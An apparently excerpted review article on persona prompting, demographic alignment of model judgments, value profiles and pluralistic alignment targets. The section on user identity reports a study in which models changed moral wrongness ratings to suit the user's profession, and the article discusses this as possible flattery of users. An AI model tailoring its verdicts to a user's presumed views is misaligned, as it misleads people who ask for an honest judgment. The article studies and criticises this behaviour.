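Eleven of the 23 models were base models, trained only to predict text. Personas brought ten of these closer to people's ratings. The other 12 had further training to follow instructions, as chatbots do. Personas brought five of them closer to people's ratings, moved five further away and made no difference to two.

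The average for the instruction-trained models hid differences between groups. Personas moved these models closer to White people, men, and people whose highest qualification was from high school or college, but further from Black and Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. The shift away was largest for Black raters. Models told to answer as a Black person were further from Black raters than they were with no persona, by 0.13 steps on the five-point scale across all tasks and 0.30 steps for offensiveness.

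The table shows what went wrong, using offensiveness ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. It gives each group's real difference from the average rating and how far the persona moved the instruction-trained models' ratings.

| Group | Real difference from average | Shift caused by persona |
|---|---|---|
| White | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| Black | +5.2 | +8.0 |
| Asian | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| Men | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Women | +0.3 | +3.9 |

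Black raters found the texts more offensive than average, but the persona overshot by about half. Women's ratings were very close to the average, so an accurate persona for women would have barely changed the ratings.

Without personas, the models rated the emails' politeness at 38 on average, compared with 58 for people. Personas improved the match, largely because they generally raised the ratings and so brought them closer to everyone's, rather than because they reflected differences between groups. Only 5 of 11 personas moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed.

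Larger models matched people better overall, but personas did not help them more than they helped smaller models. Today's strongest models therefore may not have solved the problem, although the largest model in this study had 70 billion parameters and the study included no leading commercial model. Rating offensiveness is also a different task from judging family dilemmas, so personas may not help the same groups in both.

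Adding more traits to a persona doesn't reliably bring a model's answers closer to people's. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested every combination of the recorded traits in five datasets, using five small open models. Agreement with people was usually highest with one to three traits, and never with the full set. On toxicity, a Mistral model's agreement score rose from 0.276 to 0.323 (1 would be perfect agreement) when the prompt gave a rater's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no traits.

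Part of this pattern could come from how the researchers selected the best personas. Eight traits can form 92 combinations of one to three traits but only one combination of all eight, so short personas had many more chances to score well by luck. Luck can't explain the whole pattern, because the 126 combinations of four or five traits rarely scored best. But the gains from the best combinations would probably shrink on new data.

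Researchers also can't choose persona traits just by finding which ones best predict human ratings. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found no significant relationship between how strongly a trait predicted those ratings and how much it helped a model.

### Flattening and caricature

Personas fail mainly through flattening, where the simulated people are too alike within a group or between groups, and caricature, where the model exaggerates what distinguishes a group.

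Wu and Dreher found flattening in their study of the doctor who reports fraudulent billing. They gave five models profiles that matched the age, gender and student status of two human samples. The samples' average ages differed by 15.7 years, but an age difference of that size changed the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points on a six-point scale, and usually by less than 0.10. When the doctor reported the fraud internally or to a regulator, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same score for acting out of duty under every persona, while real participants' scores varied. The human data did not include individual demographics, so the study can't show how much age should have affected the ratings.

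Longer persona descriptions can make flattening worse. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that more detailed personas became more similar to each other, in both the models' internal representations and their answers. The personas also failed to preserve real disagreements between subgroups.

Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) provide a clear case of caricature in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*. They asked four models to rate statements from moral foundations research and compared the answers with those of American liberals and conservatives. Some prompts only named an ideology, while others also described a character, such as a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in small-town Iowa.

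Adding the characters made the simulation of conservatives much less accurate. With the ideology alone, the models' purity and authority scores were each about half a standard deviation from real conservatives' scores. With the characters, they were 2.30 standard deviations too high on purity and 2.64 too high on authority. By the same measure, people clearly on the left and people clearly on the right differ by only about 1.3 standard deviations on authority, based on Haidt's correlation.

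Flattening inflates these figures, because they are relative to the spread of the answers and the characters' answers varied little. The raw difference was still large, at about 1.4 points on a six-point scale for both foundations. So a model can exaggerate a group's average view while understating the disagreement within it.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* reports that writing persona prompts in an interview format, and indicating a group through names instead of explicit labels, can reduce stereotyping. Researchers who use names should check which group the model associates with each name.

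### Personas on real dilemmas

Russo and colleagues tested personas on everyday dilemmas. They collected 22,451 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, written between July and December 2024, along with 684,360 replies. They kept only replies that judged the poster either in the wrong or not in the wrong, and excluded those that faulted everyone or no one.

Models may have memorized posts from the forum, and their judgments tend to favor whoever is telling the story. To reduce both problems, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite each post as a neutral account. The model then checked each account three times for signs that it came from the forum, and they kept the 7.2% that were never flagged. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments.

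The rewriting reduced the models' bias toward the storyteller. But the commenters had judged the original posts, while the models judged the rewritten ones. In a check with 100 people, readers of the two versions largely agreed about who was involved and what had happened. They were not asked for verdicts, so a change of tone could still explain some of the gap between the models and the commenters.

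The two versions of the paper also differ on the human verdicts. In the published version, 63% of comments found the writer in the wrong and 27% in the right. In the earlier version, from 2025, Russo and colleagues reported these figures the other way around. Readers can't tell whether the models were too lenient without knowing which version is correct.

The ten models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, o1 and o3-mini; Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet; and DBRX, Llama 3, Mistral Large and Qwen 1.5. Developers have since replaced all of them. The researchers tried two kinds of persona. One had an age and gender drawn at random from forum users' self-descriptions. The other had scores for age, gender and partisanship inferred from the forums where commenters had posted. A third method used no personas and instead treated the models as a panel, drawing each answer from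 one chosen at random.

| Method | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Personas from self-reported traits | 29 points |
| Personas from inferred traits | 27 points |
| OpenAI's models, no persona | 23–25 points |
| Other models, no persona | 29–34 points |
| Panel of models | 22 points |
| Sampled value profiles | 8 points |

Russo and colleagues conclude that personas did worse than OpenAI's models alone, but they don't say which model they used for the personas. If it was GPT-4o mini, the personas added only 2 to 4 points to its 25-point gap. If the figures average all ten models, whose mean gap without personas was 29 points, self-reported traits made no difference and inferred traits helped slightly.

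The experiment also can't show whether any persona judged like the group it represented. The researchers compared the combined answers of all the personas with those of all the commenters, so they measured only the overall difference and couldn't tell whether, for example, female personas judged like real women.

The panel has an advantage partly because its acceptance rate is the average of the models' rates. Apart from sampling noise, its gap therefore can't exceed the average of their gaps. If one model always accepts an act and another never does, a panel of the two will look evenly divided, even though each model always gives the same answer.

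### Sampling values instead of traits

The method with the 8-point gap describes values instead of demographics. Russo and colleagues used a language model to list the values mentioned in each rationale. Software and five human reviewers then reduced 3,783 expressions to 60 values, such as family, honesty and privacy. The models relied on far fewer of these than people did. The models' ten most common values made up 82% of their mentions, compared with 35% for people's ten most common. Autonomy accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

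To widen the range, the researchers generated value profiles in five steps:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in all the human rationales. This gives a forum-wide share for each value.
2. Group the dilemmas by topic and draw a separate set of shares for each topic from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to 1. The forum-wide shares set its average.
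3. For each dilemma, draw as many value profiles from its topic's shares as there are human judgments. A profile for the tuition dilemma might be family 0.5, responsibility 0.3 and autonomy 0.2.
4. Give the model one profile at a time and tell it to judge the dilemma entirely by those values.
5. Compare the share of "acceptable" answers with the human share.

A number called α controls how closely the topics follow the forum as a whole. If a value's forum-wide share is g, its share in a topic typically varies by:

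standard deviation = √(g(1 − g) / (α + 1))

For autonomy, with g = 5.5%, this is 6.9 percentage points when α is 10 and 3.2 when α is 50.

Russo and colleagues tried five settings of α and chose 10, which gave the smallest gap. The gap was 18 points with α at 1, 12 at 20 and 14 at 50. That sensitivity is surprising. Fitting a topic's shares would normally combine the forum-wide shares with counts from the topic:

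topic share = (α × forum-wide share + mentions of the value in the topic) / (α + all mentions in the topic)

If autonomy made up 100 of a topic's 1,000 mentions, this would give 10.0% with α at 10 and 9.8% with α at 50, so the choice of α should barely matter. The paper's formula leaves out the topic's counts. That might explain the difference, but it would also mean the profiles reflect topics less than the description suggests.

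### Checking the 5-point and 8-point gaps

On the most divided dilemmas, value profiles reduced the gap from 31 points to 5. A 5-point gap is below the sampling floor, which is about 10 points with 32 human and 32 model answers per dilemma.

Positive and negative gaps canceling out can't explain the result if the calculation followed the paper's definition, which averages the absolute gap for each dilemma. Another possible explanation is that the model gave more than 32 answers per dilemma. The researchers repeated the tests of α ten times, and if they pooled those answers before calculating each gap, there would be about 320 per dilemma. A fair coin tossed 320 times would also score about 5 points on these dilemmas. Even so, the profiles may only have made the model's verdicts more evenly divided.

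The average over all dilemmas is stronger evidence, because coin flips would match people's answers poorly on dilemmas where people agree. But the reported gap may be implausibly small. The dataset has nearly equal numbers of dilemmas at each of five levels of agreement, from almost even splits to near-unanimity. With 32 answers on each side, sampling error alone would produce an average gap of about 8 points across the five levels. The reported gap is therefore about what a model would score if it knew the true acceptance rate for every dilemma. A general list of values seems unlikely to provide that information, so other researchers should repeat the calculation before relying on the result.

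The main test is also somewhat circular. The profiles came from rationales that the same forum's commenters had written to defend the verdicts under study, and the researchers chose α using the same dilemmas. They then tried the method on 300 other dilemmas from the forum, where the gap was 11 points, compared with 24 for the panel. This is better evidence because those dilemmas had not contributed to the list of values. It still comes from one English-speaking forum, so it does not show whether the same profiles would match an older or more religious population.

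Profiles built from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory did not improve on the panel. Specific values such as privacy or punctuality may suit everyday disputes better than categories such as authority.

Because people who ask a chatbot for advice usually see one answer rather than 32, Russo and colleagues combined several profiles into a single reply and showed it to 100 people alongside an ordinary one. Participants rated the combined reply 0.35 points higher on a seven-point scale for reflecting several perspectives, and preferred it overall in 51.6% of 500 comparisons. The paper reports this preference as statistically significant, but the usual margin of error for 500 choices is about 4 percentage points, so the result could easily be due to chance.

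### Value profiles of individuals

Russo and colleagues' profiles describe the forum as a whole, whereas *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate profile for each person. Gemini 1.5 Pro summarized the values behind some of a person's past ratings in a short text, such as "high tolerance for offensive language". The researchers trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from this text.

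The researchers compared these profiles with demographics and with the past ratings themselves. They measured how much each raised the probability that the model gave to a person's real answer:

information gained = average of log(probability with the description) − log(probability without it)

If a description raises the probability of the real answer from 50% to 60%, the gain is 0.18, using natural logarithms.

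Past ratings were the most informative. Value profiles kept more than 70% of that information in the four large datasets. Demographics generally added little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive and demographics outperformed the profiles.

Grouping people by their values also predicted their answers better than grouping them by any single trait. In the political survey, four groups based on value profiles did better than ideology, though they largely matched the split between liberals and conservatives. In a dataset on harmful chatbot replies, the groups instead differed in their sensitivity to toxicity, and each mixed people of different ages, genders and ethnicities.

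This comparison favors value profiles because writing one requires several of a person's earlier ratings, while a demographic description requires none. Also, no result in the study shows that value profiles predict people's moral verdicts better than age or religion does, because the one large dataset of moral judgments had no demographic data and its "raters" were values, rights and duties instead of people.

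### How much demographics explain

In the earlier *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) calculated how much of the variation in people's ratings came from their recorded traits and how much from the text they were rating. This gives a sense of how much any persona could achieve. The table shows three of their ten datasets, along with a survey question about the 2012 US presidential election.

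| What people judged or chose | Explained by traits | Explained by text | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability, mostly US crowdworkers | 9.7% | 33.5% | 56.8% |
| Social acceptability, volunteers in 87 countries | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% |
| Toxicity of online comments | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Presidential vote | 71.9% | – | 28.1% |

The two datasets on social acceptability are the closest to moral judgment, and their results differ. One of them, Social Chemistry 101, has only 137 crowdworkers. A combination of age, gender and income may single out one or two of them, so the 9.7% could partly reflect their personal habits. The vote was much more predictable, but the traits used to predict it included political attitudes and behavior as well as demographics.

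Hu and Collier also tested personas on survey questions. The more strongly traits predicted people's answers, the more personas helped. They had little effect where traits explained little, because a persona can't add information beyond those traits. The best model captured 81% of the variation that a statistical model of the same traits could explain.

Newer studies have found the same limit with more detailed personas. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) tested predictions of individual survey respondents' answers to 164 questions. Accuracy was 73.4% with an empty persona, 74.6% with 14 demographic traits and 74.8% with a full description of the person, compared with 62.9% for random guessing. Most of the accuracy therefore came from knowing how people in general answer.

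*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that GPT-4.1, given full personas, predicted the average answer to each question fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77. But it explained only 4.4% of the variation in how individuals differed from those averages. It did better on questions about which policies people supported, which fits the earlier finding that personas work best for politics.

### When researchers still need demographics

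Groups can differ widely in their moral judgments even when group membership explains little about individuals. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size accept the refusal to pay tuition. Group membership explains 4% of the variation in verdicts, and guesses based on it would be wrong 40% of the time. But a model that matched the first group's acceptance rate would be 20 percentage points away from the second's.

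For this reason, value profiles can't replace demographics in a study of whose judgments a model reproduces. They may explain why older and younger judges disagree, but researchers need the judges' ages to tell whether the model agrees less with the older ones. Sorensen and colleagues similarly note that demographics remain important for measuring disparities between groups and checking that a sample represents everyone. Researchers also need demographics to find out whether value profiles describe some groups less accurately than others.

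In Sorensen and colleagues' tests, the best predictions generally came from using both values and demographics. An alignment study could ask panel members for their demographic traits, their verdicts on most of the dilemmas and a short account of their values. It could then use the values to predict verdicts and the traits to score each group.

Researchers who want to use personas for a group they can't fully survey should first recruit some of its members and collect their verdicts on a sample of the dilemmas. If the model's answers with the persona are no closer to those verdicts than its answers without it, researchers should not use the persona to predict the group's verdicts on the remaining dilemmas.

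## Deciding whether a model should match group judgments

If a model judges the tuition refusal more leniently than older people do, the gap doesn't show whether the model is neglecting their views or is right. Researchers and developers first have to decide what a model should do when people disagree. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, separates this decision from the choice of whose judgments define success, which could be everyone's, one country's or one subgroup's.

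### Four targets

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three targets. A model can match the spread of answers in a population, present the range of reasonable answers, or adapt to a particular perspective. A fourth option is to give everyone the same well-argued answer. Suppose 60% of people accept the refusal, and 100 users ask a model about it:

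| Target | What the 100 users receive | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|
| Match the population | 60 read "acceptable" and 40 read "wrong" | 0 points |
| Present the range | All 100 read the case for each verdict | No single verdict to score |
| Adapt to the user | Each reads a verdict that follows from their own values | Depends on who asks |
| Give one answer | All 100 read the same verdict and argument | 40 or 60 points |

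A large pooled gap is therefore a failure on the first target but unavoidable on the fourth.

Matching a population's judgments makes most sense in research, for example when a social scientist tries out a survey on a model before paying people to take it. Matching is much harder to defend as a way of giving advice, because two users with the same dilemma could get opposite verdicts by chance, and neither would learn that the other view exists.

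Majorities can also be wrong. Many past societies accepted slavery, and a model that matched their opinions would usually have defended it. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would repeat harmful opinions that are common, and suggest restricting it to reasonable answers. They also ask which population a general chatbot should match, which has no obvious answer when its users live in many countries.

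Presenting the range of reasonable answers is called Overton pluralism, after the political term for the ideas that a public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. This approach suits advice on contested questions because users see the considerations and decide for themselves. An earlier method used several community-specific models and another model to summarize their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present several perspectives.

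The main objection is that someone has to decide which views are reasonable. A fringe view will appear equal to a well-supported one if the range is too wide, and minority views will disappear if it is too narrow. For example, if a developer includes only verdicts with at least 5% support, the model would leave out a verdict held by 60% of a religious minority that makes up 4% of the population, and by nobody else, because its overall support is 2.4%. A developer who hadn't recorded religion wouldn't know that this community's majority view was missing. One remedy is to set the range separately for each group, which *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* identifies as future work.

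*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats adapting to a user's values as a form of "steerable" pluralism. The case for adapting is strongest when a user already has a moral outlook and wants help applying it. A model that can reason from only one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it. But developers still have to decide which outlooks a model should refuse to adopt, and broad labels can reduce people to stereotypes. Adapting can also deprive users of useful disagreement. Someone who puts loyalty to a brother first might never read the argument that their own children have a stronger claim.

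The argument for giving every user the same answer is consistency. If the refusal is wrong, it is wrong whoever asks. A model that gives its reasons also lets users check them for mistakes, and a single answer doesn't have to follow a mistaken majority. The objection is that a company would be deciding moral questions for all its users, and any error would reach all of them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) begins by rejecting the idea that one person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. A single answer is easiest to justify for acts such as torturing someone for fun, and much harder for the tuition dilemma.

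### How the choice of raters changes training

Developers often train models on people's ratings of their responses, so the choice of raters can influence a model's behavior even if nobody has decided whose judgments it should match. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how much this choice matters in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (AAAI 2026). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and rated each response on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

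Men found the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants found them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered answers, so they probably describe differences in odds rather than in average ratings. People also disagreed within groups. Agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 in the six groups compared, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

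Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from opposing groups, repeating each experiment with seven small open models. They also varied three technical choices:

- **The rating scale.** Raters' five-point answers could stay as they were or become a choice between "agree" and "disagree".
- **The handling of disagreement.** Training could use every rating or only the majority's.
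- **The training method.** Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model write several responses and rewards those that score above their average.

The first option in each row of the table produced the more emotionally aware or less toxic model. For the technical choices, the difference is one published effect minus the other.

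| Comparison | Quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal or conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| White or Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| DPO or GRPO | Emotional awareness | 0.055 |
| Female or male raters | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| Every rating or majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |

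The paper also describes the differences between rater groups as 3 to 5 percentage points. Its conclusion that technical choices had stronger effects holds for toxicity, where the training method mattered four times as much as the raters' gender. But the rating scale mattered only slightly more than gender, and for emotional awareness the training method mattered about as much as the raters' politics or ethnicity.

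Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, while training only on the responses on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement contains useful information. The difference may also be due to the amount of training data, because raters agreed completely on only about 15% of the 1,761 responses, or roughly 260. Averaging the ratings is a fairer comparison because it keeps every response, and it reduced toxicity almost as much as using all the ratings (0.229). Majority voting reduced it less (0.158), which is reasonable evidence against discarding minority ratings.

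The study doesn't show which group's ratings a developer should prefer. GPT-4o mini scored all the trained models, so "more emotionally aware" means a higher score from GPT-4o mini. A model trained on Black raters' feedback could suit Black users better and still get a lower score. To test this, researchers would have to ask new raters from each group to compare the models.

### Whose advice do people prefer?

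*Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) comes closer to such a comparison. It analyzes more than 1,300 choices between pairs of responses to everyday dilemmas, including one about a relative who asks for money when the user is also short of it. About 200 people made the choices and completed a questionnaire about their own empathy. The responses came from nine models that are now old.

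Claude 3 Opus ranked first overall. Llama 3 70B ranked fifth overall but in the top two among people with high empathy, while Qwen1.5 110B ranked in the top two among people with low empathy. Llama's responses included more acknowledgment of feelings, and Qwen's offered practical suggestions sooner. Women tended to rank Llama higher and Qwen lower than men did.

Qwen's rank also differed by as many as seven places between British and American participants, but the sample included 181 people from Britain and only 26 from the United States. If the Americans made a proportionate share of the comparisons, each model's rank among them depends on about 20 choices, with a margin of error of around 22 percentage points. Wang and colleagues link the difference to greater empathy among the British, but the Americans have higher scores in their table.

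These rankings measure which response people liked, not whether they agreed with its verdict. Two readers could agree that the writer should pay for the brother's tuition, but one might want sympathy first and the other a budget. A model could accommodate both by changing its tone without changing its judgment. Since preferences seemed to vary with empathy as well as gender, asking users what kind of response they want would also be better than guessing from their gender.

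### When a user's identity changes the verdict

Models may adapt their judgments even when nobody asks them to. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) tested this in 12,000 conversations. Unlike the persona studies, it gave the model no role to play. The simulated user had one of 20 professions, such as judge, social worker or debt collector, and wrote four messages about ordinary work problems. The messages named the profession once and expressed no moral views. The user then asked the model how wrong a certain act seemed to it and requested only a number from 0 to 100.

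The ten acts came from the philosopher Bernard Gert's list of common moral rules and included killing, deceiving, cheating, breaking the law and depriving someone of pleasure. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each rated every combination of profession and act 30 times. Both are small models without extended reasoning, so larger models that reason before answering might behave differently.

Profession affected both models' ratings of all ten acts. GPT-4.1 mini's average ratings differed between the most lenient and the harshest of the 20 professions by 36.8 points for depriving someone of pleasure and 36.2 points for breaking the law. Gemini's largest difference was 21.7 points, for breaking the law. Its ratings for killing averaged 99.5 and varied little. Most pairs of professions were closer together than these extremes.

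Many shifts were what one might expect from the user's profession. Both models tended to judge lawbreaking more harshly when the user was a debt collector or repossession agent than when the user was a community organizer. GPT-4.1 mini gave its highest rating for cheating when the user supervised casino tables. For some users, including judges, it rated breaking the law as worse than killing.

The experiment had no neutral condition, because in early trials the models assumed some profession even when the user hadn't given one. So we can't tell which professions moved the ratings away from a model's usual answer. Fourie and colleagues note that other wordings of the messages would have produced different ratings. Without ratings from real debt collectors or judges, we also can't know whether the shifts reflect what those people believe.

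Sometimes a verdict should depend on a person's profession. A doctor who asks whether to tell a patient's wife about an illness has a duty of confidentiality that a neighbor doesn't have. Even questions about killing may need different answers for soldiers in combat and doctors caring for dying patients, two examples given by Fourie and colleagues. In these cases, profession changes the facts of the dilemma, so the answer about the doctor's duty should be the same if a neighbor asks on the doctor's behalf.

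One test is to keep the person in the dilemma the same and change only who is asking. If the verdict changes, the model is probably giving users the views it associates with people like them. By this standard, the profession effect looks like a fault, because the users asked about acts in general rather than their own conduct.

A more charitable explanation is that the model was judging different acts for different users. "Breaking the law" could mean many things, and the model may have imagined an unlawful protest when talking to a community organizer and a theft when talking to a repossession agent. Repeating the experiment with fully described cases, such as the tuition dilemma, would help show whether the model was doing this or flattering users.

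It would be a mistake for a model to answer people with their group's presumed views, even if it had those views right. Some members disagree with the group's majority, and the rest would only hear their own opinion repeated when they had asked for a judgment.

The problem may extend beyond professions. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Sabri and colleagues) tested four models with 315 combinations of user age, culture and gender, and found that these traits strongly affected how the models expressed empathy. Adding several traits at once could weaken or reverse the expected effect. Different kinds of sympathy may be appropriate for different people, but the study is another reason not to assume that a model ignores who is asking.

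### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 separates style from substance. Style should adapt to the user's language, culture and individual preferences, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Objectivity remains a stronger default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

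Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), quotes an example in which a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision on the powers of government agencies. The approved response gives the views of supporters and critics, while the disapproved one adopts a liberal slant without saying so. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* says that users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization.

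The model may still use priorities that a person has stated. In an example from Infobae, it compares job offers using the person's earlier wish for predictable hours, but it must state that assumption and let the person correct it. On contested political topics, its default is close to presenting the range of views, and it adapts to a perspective only when explicitly asked. The same approach would work for the tuition dilemma. The model should give advice based on Catholic teaching to a user who asks for it, but if a user merely mentioned going to mass, it should not change its verdict without explaining why.

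The document describes OpenAI's aims, which the company says its models don't fully achieve yet. Developers could measure how closely a model follows the rule by repeating the profession experiment with political and religious identities.

OpenAI has also compared its rules with public opinion. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and had a model rank responses according to the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and that disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed some of its rules as a result. But agreement could be much lower than the 80% average in some groups.

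### Responding to a measured gap

Suppose a study finds that older people fault the tuition refusal much more often than a model does. If the model is meant to simulate public opinion, its developers should try to reduce the gap. If it is meant to present the range of views, they should instead check whether its responses include the older judges' usual verdict and explain it fairly. If it is meant to adapt to users, older people can state their values and then assess whether its advice follows from them. Giving every older user a stricter verdict would reduce the gap, but it would also stereotype them.

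If the model should give everyone the same answer, the developers need to examine the older judges' reasons. They would have reason to change the answer if the judges had noticed something the model did not account for, such as the brother's past support for the writer, but not if the judges had misread the story and thought the writer had no children.

For everyday dilemmas, the most defensible default is for a model to present the main views and let users ask for advice based on their stated values. For serious harms that almost every moral outlook condemns, one clear answer is better. Alignment researchers should state what a model is meant to do before they call a gap between its judgments and a group's a failure, because the same gap can be a defect in a model that simulates survey responses and acceptable in one that gives advice.
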